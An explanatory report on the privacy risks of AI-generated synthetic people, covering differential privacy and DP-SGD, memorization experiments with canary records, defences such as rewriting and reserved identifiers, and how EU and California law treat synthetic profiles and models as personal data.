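The core idea, as Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, is that a result should be roughly the same whether or not any single person's data went into it. To make this precise, take two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, such as a hospital's files with and without Marian Holt's. A randomized procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

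probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × (probability that M(D′) is in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small extra probability that the rule allows on top. The table shows what three values of epsilon permit if delta is close enough to zero to ignore.

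| Epsilon | Most that one record can multiply a probability | Most certain an attacker can become about membership, starting from 50% | Most members an attack can flag at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

By itself, an epsilon of 8 would allow an attack that is almost always right. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini call it a "fairly weak" guarantee in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022). Real attacks are usually much less accurate than the limit allows, because the limit has to cover the most exposed record and the best possible attacker.

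The limit also applies to a whole collection of synthetic people. If phone numbers are generated from random digits, Marian Holt's has a 0.014% chance of appearing in 1.4 million profiles. Training on her record could raise that chance to at most 0.10% with an epsilon of 2, but as much as 42% with an epsilon of 8.

### Clip, add noise and count

The standard way to train a model under this rule is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, each record produces a gradient, a list of small parameter changes that would make the record more probable, and the software applies the average for a batch of records. DP-SGD first limits the length of each gradient. *LLM-CEG* (2026), a framework for privacy audits, includes the formula:

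clipped gradient = gradient ÷ max(1, length of gradient ÷ C)

If C is 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 1, while a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. Text that the model can't predict, such as a random phone number, tends to produce long gradients, so clipping weakens its effect on the model the most.

The software then adds random noise in proportion to C. If a thousand records in the batch mention Dayton, Ohio, they all push the model towards predicting "Ohio" after "Dayton", and together they can outweigh the noise. Only one record pushes it towards Marian Holt's digits, and the noise largely hides that push.

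Every training step loses some privacy, so developers track the total against a privacy budget. The simplest rule, given in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), is that the epsilons and deltas of successive steps add up. The same rule covers repeated releases. If a hospital made a new synthetic dataset from the same records every year, each with an epsilon of 2, the total epsilon after four years would be 8. For long training runs, developers use more complex calculations that give a lower total, partly because each record is used in only some of the steps and an attacker can't tell which.

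Sampling synthetic people from the finished model doesn't increase epsilon, because it doesn't use the records again. Suppose f is any procedure that turns a model into a set of synthetic people, and S is any collection of possible outputs of f. The output is in S exactly when the model is one of those that f maps into S, and the inequality already covers that set of models. If f involves random choices, the same argument works for each possible choice. The developer can therefore generate, edit and publish any number of profiles with the same epsilon.

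### The guarantee covers only one dataset

A 2026 system for card transactions shows both the use of this property and its limit. Bouzid, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Simulators as Differentially Private Data Generators*, reduced 24 million transactions by 2,000 customers of a card dataset to 27 statistics per customer, such as age, income and the share of spending on travel. A differentially private method called AIM turned these statistics into synthetic customers, and a simulator based on a language model then wrote transactions for each one. (The paper refers to real users, but its public dataset is itself a simulation, so no actual cardholder was at risk.)

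The slides for Bouzid's June 2026 talk, *Profile-then-Simulate*, describe the language model's step as adding no privacy loss. That is correct for the 2,000 customers, but the guarantee doesn't cover people in the language model's own training data, because the privacy method was never applied to that data. If the model had memorized Marian Holt's phone number from the web, it could put the number in a synthetic customer's file without breaking the guarantee.

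The results show how much the simulator relied on what it had learned elsewhere. The researchers trained fraud detectors on the simulator's transactions and on transactions that AIM produced directly, then tested them on held-out data. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Drift is the average share of transactions that would have to change category for a feature to match the original data.

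| Epsilon | Detection, simulator | Detection, AIM alone | Drift, simulator | Drift, AIM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

About 80% of the simulated customers were retired, compared with about 50% in the original data, and their transactions clustered between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. Bouzid and colleagues conclude that the model's assumptions about typical customers overrode its instructions. The detection scores aren't fairly comparable because the simulator supplied only about 5,000 training transactions and AIM supplied 80,000, but that difference wouldn't explain such a large departure from the original data.

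Stereotypes about retired people don't expose anyone. The simulator could hardly have leaked a memorized detail either, because each transaction consisted of 12 coded categories, such as amount band and time of day. The risk would be greater if the same system also wrote names, addresses or letters to the bank.

Private fine-tuning has the same limit. Tramèr and colleagues write that it gives people in the original training data "absolutely no privacy". They add that public web pages can still be sensitive, for example when someone posts contact details for one purpose and a model repeats them for another. Some evidence suggests that knowledge from the original training survives private fine-tuning. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) privately fine-tuned GPT-J and had it write about 250 Wikipedia topics from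 its original training data. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the private and ordinary versions. They didn't test personal details, but there is no obvious reason why private fine-tuning would erase only those.

### Training the general model privately

Developers can also protect the people in a general model's original training data by using differential privacy from the start of training. VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, has 1 billion parameters and was then the largest open model trained entirely this way. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in 9 billion.

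These limits apply to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. If someone's details appear in several sequences, the limits multiply. With four sequences, the combined epsilon is 8, and training on them could make an outcome up to 2,981 times as probable. Google's training mixture included some documents as many as seven times, and each copy counts separately, so a single web page could have a combined epsilon of 14. Training on all seven copies could then make an outcome up to 1.2 million times as probable. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in their announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many.

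In practice, the protection seems better than these limits suggest. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model produced no exact or close copies, although every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had produced some. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about three copies per million passages on this test.

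Ramesh and colleagues also tested repetition directly, by training GPT-2 on the capitals of fictional places. With an epsilon of 13 or lower, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The test used only five facts at each level of repetition, and GPT-2 is a small model, so the result doesn't show that a widely published phone number would be safe in a larger one.

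Private training makes models much less knowledgeable. The privately trained VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the similar-sized Gemma 3 scored 40% and GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6%. When Ramesh and colleagues had VaultGemma and Gemma 3 write encyclopedia articles on AI, about 43% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 52% of Gemma 3's.

That matters less for inventing people than for answering questions, since a fictional piano tuner's life doesn't have to be true. But the model still has to write well enough to be useful, and VaultGemma performs roughly like an ordinary model from five years before its release. Ramesh and colleagues still chose it as the privately pretrained model for their tests in September 2026. In a talk that June, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a way for companies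 to fine-tune models on their own data. Fine-tuning VaultGemma privately on hospital records would give some formal protection to both the patients and the people in its original training data.

### Comparing defences on patient records

Many developers would rather clean or rewrite records than accept the drawbacks of private training. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, October 2026) compared these options in one experiment. The researchers used software to generate 5,000 synthetic patient records, each with a name, address, Social Security number, medical problems and medications. They then added 100 canaries. Each one copied the medical details of one record, gave them to a made-up patient and ended with an invented medicine, such as "Mabsartinib". The researchers split the canaries into five groups of 20 and inserted each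 canary 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, depending on its group, which brought the training set to 7,340 records.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and gpt-oss-20b, on this data in six ways:

- Direct training used the records unchanged.
- PII scrubbing replaced names, addresses and similar identifiers with placeholders.
- Private training used DP-SGD with an epsilon of 8.
- Goldfish, a method against verbatim memorization, left about a quarter of the tokens out of the training objective, always the same ones for the same text.
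- Rewriting had another model paraphrase every record and keep all the medical facts.
- Privacy-aware rewriting told that model to replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible fictional one.

To measure leakage, the researchers gave each fine-tuned model a canary's record up to the invented medicine. They then ranked the true name against 6,300 similar names that had never appeared in training, according to the probability the model gave each one. The exposure of a canary is

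log₂(6,301) − log₂(rank of the true name)

which is 12.6 if the true name comes first and averages about 1.4 if the ranks are random. The table gives the average exposure and the share of canaries whose medicine came first.

| Method | Qwen, exposure | Qwen, first | gpt-oss, exposure | gpt-oss, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
| Direct training | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
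| PII scrubbing | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.38 | 53% | 8.90 | 37% |
| Rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 7.85 | 30% | 4.91 | 7% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 24% | 4.03 | 6% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
| Private training | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |

PII scrubbing made hardly any difference because it removes identifiers, and a medicine isn't one. The scrubbed records no longer had the patients' names, so the models had connected the medicine with the rest of the medical history instead. But a medical history can identify someone too. Anyone who already knew most of Marian Holt's history could learn the missing part.

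Leakage also depended on the model and on how often a canary was repeated. After direct training, Qwen wrote the invented medicine 16% of the time for canaries inserted once and 99% of the time for those inserted 64 times. For gpt-oss, the rates were about one in 37,000 and 69%. Qwen's 16% is compatible with the evidence that a single mention usually isn't enough, because one record in 7,340 is a far larger share of the data than one page in a web-sized collection, and the models went through the records twice.

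Private training kept the probability below one in 100 billion at every level of repetition, about the same as with no fine-tuning. The formal guarantee would have allowed a probability of about one in 100,000 for a canary inserted once, mostly because of the delta the researchers chose, and almost any probability for one inserted 64 times. However, the private models were worse at predicting new patient records, ranking below most of the other fine-tuned models.

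Zhao and colleagues favour privacy-aware rewriting as the best compromise, since it protected most canaries and reduced ability less. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the average exposure was almost as low as with private training. Despite the low average, the medicine still ranked first for five canaries in Qwen. One canary inserted 16 times was generated in 0.5% of attempts, while the next most exposed in its group was generated about once in 100 billion attempts. The pipeline rewrote each copy separately, so a repeated record gave the rewriter more chances to miss something. If it missed the medicine in 1% of rewrites, the chance of at least one miss in 64 copies would be 47%.

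The test may also make rewriting look safer than it is. A medicine that nobody has heard of stands out, so a capable model can recognise that it needs replacing. But a piano tuner with multiple sclerosis has an ordinary job and a known illness. Only the combination identifies her, so a rewriter that looks for unusual words could leave both in place. Repeating the experiment with secrets of that kind would be worthwhile.

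The pipeline also created a risk in one of the published examples. The original canary's Social Security number began with 999, which the US government never assigns. GPT-5.5 replaced it with one beginning with 624, following instructions to use "realistic surrogate values, not placeholders". The change protects the person in the record, but the new number could belong to someone else.

Nor do these figures show how often the secrets would appear in released synthetic patients, because the researchers supplied the beginning of each record.

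As a less expensive check, GPT-5.6 compared the original and rewritten records and scored their privacy. These scores closely tracked the leakage that the researchers later measured in Qwen (a correlation of 0.89). Its quality scores were misleading, because the rewrites it rated higher tended to produce less capable models. The check needs an original record, so it doesn't work for people invented from a prompt.

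### Keeping real details out of invented people

Generating profiles from a prompt alone involves no private dataset to protect, so the practical measures apply to the model's training data and the details in each profile. The table shows what each measure can prevent at each of the four degrees of resemblance.

| Measure | Shared name | Single real identifier | Two linked facts | Whole profile |
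|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates from training data | No | Some memorized matches | Some memorized matches | Some memorized matches |
| Drawing traits independently | No | No | Memorized matches | Memorized matches |
| Using reserved identifiers | No | Yes, for the types covered | Only links to those identifiers | No |
| Checking the output | Mostly famous people | If the checker can find it | If the checker can find them | If the checker can find the person |

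None of the measures reliably prevents a shared name, but that is the weakest kind of match.

Removing duplicates from training data substantially reduced the risk of extraction in a 2022 study by Kandpal and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues. Only the model's developer can do this, and it works best for identical or nearly identical pages. If someone's number appears in different surrounding text on each page, the developer would have to find and remove every copy of the number itself to protect that person. Developers also deliberately repeat some documents they consider better training material, as Google did for VaultGemma.

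Software can avoid reproducing memorized links between traits by drawing each trait independently, such as a name from one public table, a town from another and a job from a third. It can still produce a real person's combination by chance. Fully independent traits also create implausible people, such as 19-year-old retired surgeons.

*ProfileFoundry* avoids this with general rules. Its software draws an age first, allows a bachelor's degree only from age 21 and a doctorate only from 25, and gives members of a household compatible ages and addresses. Many of these rules are the designers' own assumptions, and the resulting population did not match official statistics on age, education and marital status as closely as they intended.

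The benefit shrinks if a language model then fills in the other details. In the *Privasis* pipeline, the model still chose the surname and phone number. If software happens to pick a real woman's name, a request for a biography of "Marian Holt, a piano tuner in Dayton" might also lead the model to recall her. It is safer to have the model write the biography with a blank for the name and have software fill in the blank afterward. The name then can't influence what the model writes, although the biography could still resemble a real person's.

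Reserved identifiers prevent both memorized and coincidental matches, because no real person can have them. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 fictional people to test methods for making models forget personal information. Their Social Security numbers start with 900, which no real person's number can. *ProfileFoundry* gives everyone an email address ending in ".example", a domain that an internet standard has reserved since 1999. The American phone numbers reserved for fiction, such as Marian Holt's, serve the same purpose, but each area code has only 100 of them, so people in a large collection would have to share.

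Reserving one identifier doesn't make the others safe. According to a companion paper, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues' *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), these people's phone numbers were ten random digits. If 5% of all ten-digit combinations were in use, about 25 of the 500 people would have a stranger's number. Their email addresses had the form firstname_lastname@me.com, and me.com is a working Apple domain. Their home addresses combined a street address from one state with a city and ZIP code from another. The result usually doesn't exist, but it can, because many cities have a 100 Main Street. *LUME* states that its method avoids the privacy risk "entirely", but this is true only of the Social Security numbers.

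The main argument against reserved identifiers is that they are unrealistic. A program trained on them to remove personal details might learn that Social Security numbers start with 900 and miss the real ones. Developers who need realistic numbers for training can keep them out of the published collection, or at least away from any software that might call or send messages.

Output checks are most dependable when they replace details without having to judge whether those details are real. Software can find nearly every phone number in a finished profile and overwrite it with one reserved for fiction, whether the model memorized the original or made it up. Telling the model to use reserved numbers is less reliable, since it may ignore the instruction or add a second number later. A life story can't be replaced this way. If a profile correctly combines a private person's job, town and illness,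 a checker can catch the match only with information about that person.

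## Are synthetic people personal data in law?

Some synthetic people are personal data under EU law, but most that a model invents from a prompt probably aren't. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people see, correct and delete data about themselves and requires organisations to have a legal basis for using it. It has no special rule for synthetic output, so a profile counts as personal data if it relates to an identifiable living person, whatever its maker intended. The EU's highest court doesn't seem to have decided a case about synthetic people, so lawyers have to reason from other cases, including ones about an exam script and a failed Spanish bank.

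### The argument that nobody is in the data

Makers of synthetic people often argue that a profile describes a person who doesn't exist, so it identifies nobody, so it isn't personal data.

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...", meaning a human being and not a company. A synthetic profile that identifies nobody real is therefore not personal data, but a profile of an invented person can still identify a real one. Joan Pruitt, a synthetic patient, has the age, job, town and illness of a real piano tuner, so the tuner's neighbours could recognise the real patient from the profile. The definition covers indirect as well as direct identification, so a record with a false name can still be personal data.

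Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory notes that courts use to interpret the regulation, sets the standard for anonymity. Deciding whether somebody is identifiable means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the organisation that holds the data or by another person. In Opinion 28/2024, on AI models, the EDPB (2024) derives two kinds of anonymous information from the recital: information that never related to an identifiable person, and personal data that has since been made anonymous.

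A hospital that releases synthetic patients claims to have made real records anonymous, so it has to show that the process worked. Someone who generates profiles from only a prompt claims that the data never related to anyone. That claim is easier to make, but it may be false, because the model can repeat a memorized phone number that related to a real person when the model trained on it.

Both claims are only about the output. A hospital that trains a generator on patients' files uses personal data, and so does a researcher who puts a stranger's posts into a prompt. Each needs a legal basis for that step, even if every profile generated is anonymous.

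### When does information relate to someone?

In the leading case on the meaning of "relating to", the Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2017), decided that a candidate's corrected exam script was his personal data. Peter Nowak had failed the exam and asked to see his script, but Ireland's data protection commissioner took the view that it wasn't his personal data. The court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's answers showed what he knew, the examiners used them to judge his competence, and the result could affect his career.

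The Court confirmed in 2025 that one such link can be enough. Information can also relate to two people. The examiner's comments on the script were about Nowak and also expressed the examiner's opinion, so they related to both.

Suppose a synthetic profile states that Marian Holt, a piano tuner in Dayton, has multiple sclerosis, and a real woman fits the description. The profile would relate to her by purpose if an insurer used it to assess her application, and by effect if customers read it and stopped calling her. Whether it relates to her by content is harder to judge, because it describes a Marian Holt but its maker meant an invented one. Nowak's case suggests that information about one person can also relate to another, though both people in that case were real.

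### Identifiable to whom?

A record may identify a patient to her neighbours but not to a researcher in another country. The CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) explains how the law treats this difference. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing EU banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consulting company Deloitte. Each comment had a random code instead of a name, and only the Board could match the codes to the commenters. Some commenters complained that the Board hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data.

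The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because opinions are closely tied to those who express them. The comments were still personal data for the Board, which could look up the names. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters another way, such as by cross-checking with other information. But the Board still had to tell the commenters who would receive their data. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025), that duty depends on whether the Board could identify them when it collected the data, not on whether Deloitte could do so later.

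By analogy, a file of synthetic patients could be personal data for the hospital that made it and anonymous for a researcher who receives it under a strict contract. The analogy is imperfect because the Board's codes matched each comment to one author, whereas a synthetic record may mix details from several patients or copy none of them.

Publishing the file makes it much harder to claim that the data are anonymous. According to the same judgment, impersonal data can become personal when their holder makes them available to people who have reasonable means of identifying someone. The data are then personal for those people and, indirectly, for the holder. Anyone, including Marian Holt's customers, can read a public dataset, so its maker can't rely on its own inability to recognise her.

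The Court had dealt with a similar case in 2024, in which an EU body had issued a press release about a person without naming them. The EU body knew who the person was, but the Court also considered whether the public could identify them, especially by combining the press release with information on the internet. A synthetic patient with an unusual job in a named town raises much the same problem.

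When deciding whether data is personal, the Court disregards means of identification that are illegal or practically impossible, for example because they would take disproportionate time, money and labour. What is practically impossible changes as technology improves. If an AI agent can fact-check a news article for 18 cents, searching for the person behind a profile may no longer take disproportionate effort. A dataset that was anonymous at release could therefore become personal data later.

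Courts will still need technical evidence to decide what is reasonably likely. Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution* warns against reading the judgment without regard to established methods for removing identities from data and controlling disclosure in statistics. Those methods include tests of singling out, linkage and inference. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office applies similar reasoning to synthetic data in its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, which says that whether synthetic data are anonymous depends on whether somebody could infer the original personal information from them.

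### Can a false story be personal data?

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It generated a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, the town in the story. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to a real gap between his sons.

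In March 2025, the privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint for Holmen with Norway's data protection authority. noyb argues that OpenAI broke Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. It asks the authority to fine OpenAI, order it to delete the answer and adjust the model, and restrict its use of Holmen's data in the meantime. noyb's *AI hallucinations* stresses that the answer combined false accusations with real details of his life.

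Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said publicly that it was reviewing the complaint and working to reduce hallucinations. It also said the answer came from a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search. ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes, but a noyb lawyer told the BBC that a small disclaimer doesn't excuse spreading false information.

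It is hard to tell whether the model had memorized anything about Holmen. He had made other searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and noyb accepts that these could have influenced the answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* reports that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was switched off, according to noyb, but that the outlet couldn't reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Trondheim is also one of Norway's largest cities, so a model inventing a Norwegian might well place him there.

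The legal argument doesn't depend on memorization. The answer used Holmen's full name and claimed to describe him, so its content related to him even where it was false. The GDPR's accuracy rule would make little sense if false information couldn't be personal data, because there would be nothing to correct. Opinion 28/2024 also refers to personal data that are inaccurate because a model inferred them statistically.

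No regulator has ruled on the complaint. Ireland's authority took the lead in June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026. Enforcement against chatbot makers has had little lasting success elsewhere. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

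Holmen's case is also easier to decide than most cases about synthetic people, because he supplied his own name and ChatGPT presented its answer as fact. When someone asks for a fictional profile without naming anyone, the profile has a weaker link to any real person it happens to resemble.

### Applying the law to four synthetic people

The clearest case of personal data is a synthetic record that preserves a real patient's details. The content of Joan Pruitt's record comes from a real patient's file, and people who know Dayton's piano tuners could easily identify that patient. If the hospital publishes the record, it is very probably publishing personal data about her health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other information. The Court has held that when an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item can bring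 the entire set under the stricter rules. The judgment suggests that one exposed patient could affect how the law treats a whole release, although the case wasn't about synthetic data.

It is less certain that synthetic data are personal data if an attacker can only show that a patient's file was in the training data. This can reveal her diagnosis, for instance if the files came from a multiple sclerosis clinic, even if no single synthetic record describes her. The EDPB treats membership inference as a way of obtaining information about people from a model. It would be odd to ignore the same information when it came from synthetic records, but it is unclear whether the whole dataset would then count as personal data about her.

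A memorized phone number is probably personal data even if it appears under an invented name. Suppose a synthetic customer called Joan Pruitt has the number of Fernando, the Spanish engineer whom strangers kept calling. The number relates to Fernando because it reaches him, and anyone can call it and ask who has answered. The profile's maker may not know who Fernando is, but the Court has treated impersonal data as personal where the holder could lawfully get the identifying information from someone else.

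The rest of the profile isn't necessarily personal data just because the phone number is. If the profile says Joan Pruitt has diabetes, most readers would connect the illness with her, not Fernando. That could change if someone searched for the number, found his name and thought the profile described him. A company's switchboard number usually isn't personal data, and a number reserved for fiction reaches nobody.

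The law is most uncertain when a whole profile matches a real person by coincidence. Suppose a model would have written Marian Holt's name, age, job, town and illness even if she had never appeared in its training data. The definition in Article 4(1) doesn't depend on why the information fits her. Her customers could identify her, believe what they read and treat her differently, which would count as an effect under the exam case. This is a good argument for counting the profile as personal data, particularly if someone has presented it as fact.

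There are also good arguments against treating this profile as her personal data. Recital 26 excludes information that never related to an identifiable person, and this profile came from no information about her. If any accidental resemblance were enough, the makers of a million profiles would owe duties to thousands of people they had never heard of. In the Banco Popular case, the Court acknowledged that the concept of personal data has limits, and that an organisation can't have a duty to inform people it has no way of identifying. Courts would also have to consider freedom of expression, which the GDPR requires EU countries to protect in literary and artistic work.

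A sensible compromise would treat the profile as personal data once its maker learns of the match, for instance because Marian Holt complains. The maker could then easily correct or delete it. This is a suggestion for how courts might resolve the problem, since neither the GDPR nor the Court's judgments clearly establish such a rule.

A stock character usually doesn't identify a real person. Thousands of people could be called Marcus Chen and some of them write software, so a profile with only that name and occupation doesn't identify any one of them. The name was common before chatbots started repeating it, and repetition doesn't make it more identifying. But added details can narrow the profile to one person. If a fake paper names Elena Vasquez as a volcano expert at an institute where a real volcanologist has that name, readers will reasonably assume the paper refers to her.

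These results don't correspond neatly to whether a match was memorized or coincidental. A memorized first name may identify nobody, while a false profile that the model invented could harm a real person whom everyone recognises. Whether a match was memorized matters more for deciding who is responsible and whether the model itself contains personal data.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

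In July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information published *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which argued that language models don't store personal data and was meant as a discussion paper to stimulate debate. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes its reasoning that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". The Commissioner accepted that a chatbot might output personal data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, people could still ask an AI system's provider or operator for information about its inputs and outputs, or to have them corrected or deleted.

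IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* describes two main objections. Some critics say that a model effectively stores a fact, such as Donald Trump's birth date, if somebody is likely to be able to extract it. Others compare a model to coded records that someone can turn back into names. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that models store certain facts, including personal data, because they learn from web text full of such facts.

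The technical evidence favours the critics, at least for people whose details appear many times in the training data. If a model, given Marian Holt's name, assigns a probability of 99% to every digit of her number, it is hard to see what further association with her the law could require. Hamburg's view is more plausible for someone who appears once in trillions of words. A model could therefore hold personal data about a famous politician but not about an obscure piano tuner.

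Pesch (2025), in a German consultation paper, reports that the Hamburg authority explicitly gave up its position at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's use of personal data for AI training. Pesch attributes this to two independent sources, so it is a second-hand account and not an official retraction.

The EDPB took a middle position in December 2024, after Ireland's regulator asked it for a common answer. It concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, even if nobody designed it to reveal such data, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. Regulators have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, there must be only an insignificant likelihood of either of these:

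- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The standard applies to every person in the training data, so a low average risk isn't enough. It also covers cases where a user asks for a fictional customer and accidentally gets a real person's details.

The opinion doesn't give a number for "insignificant", and for synthetic people the result depends heavily on how many queries are counted. If a model writes a real phone number once in a million profiles, a novelist who wants one character will almost certainly never see it, but a collection the size of *Privasis* will probably contain it. A regulator would therefore have good reason to assess the whole collection.

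Developers must also be able to support a claim of anonymity. The EDPB tells regulators to look at how a developer chose and filtered the training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. If a regulator can't confirm from the developer's documents that the protection worked, it can find that the developer has failed its duty of accountability, even without identifying a leaked record. A model open to the public may need stronger testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

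The EDPB is firmer about models designed to reproduce someone. For example, it says that a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate that voice can't be anonymous. A persona built to give exactly the same survey answers as one real user seems similar, because its purpose is to represent that user, whereas a dataset of general characters isn't meant to represent any real person.

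This disagreement affects anyone who stores or shares a model, but it matters less to the makers of synthetic profiles because Hamburg and the EDPB agree that a model's output can be personal data. A developer therefore can't justify leaking a phone number by showing that the model's parameters contain no personal data.

### Will the EU change the definition?

The European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Millendorf notes in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* that the proposal would add three sentences to Article 4(1). In substance, information wouldn't be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. An organisation would have to consider only the means it was reasonably likely to use itself, and the data wouldn't become personal for it merely because a possible later recipient could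 identify the person.

The part about later recipients would matter most for synthetic people. For example, a software company might receive synthetic patients from a hospital, be unable to identify anyone in them and plan to publish them. Under the Banco Popular judgment, the company has to consider whether readers could recognise a patient. Under the Commission's text, the company could argue that what readers know doesn't affect whether it holds personal data. A neighbour who recognised the patient would learn just as much in either case.

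The Commission presented the change as a response to that judgment, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). But the Court had not allowed organisations to ignore later recipients. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

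EU governments have so far rejected the proposed new definition of personal data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a draft of February 20, 2026 removed it and a compromise of May 21 also left it out. The governments announced their joint position on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes or other stand-ins), according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

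The change could still be revived, because the European Parliament hadn't settled its own position when the governments announced theirs. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Once Parliament settles its position, it would have to negotiate a final text with the governments and the Commission. As of early December 2026, the existing definition still applies. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus has already amended the EU's AI Act, but it didn't change what counts as personal data.

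### California's approach

California has answered part of the question about models through legislation. Assembly Bill 1008, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, amended the state's main consumer privacy law to say that personal information can exist in many formats, including paper, video, encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This makes Hamburg's 2024 argument difficult to use in California, where personal information doesn't have to be in a recognisable record.

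Even after the amendment, the law treats a synthetic person as personal information only if it can reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or household, so a coincidental match raises much the same difficulty as in Europe. The law protects only California residents and applies mainly to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal information.

California's law is also narrower because it generally excludes information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made public, which can include details a model has memorized. If a piano tuner in Sacramento put her phone number on her website, a company could argue that the number isn't protected when it reappears in a synthetic profile. Under the GDPR, a published phone number is still personal data. Both laws would treat an illness differently from the phone number if she had told only her doctor about it.
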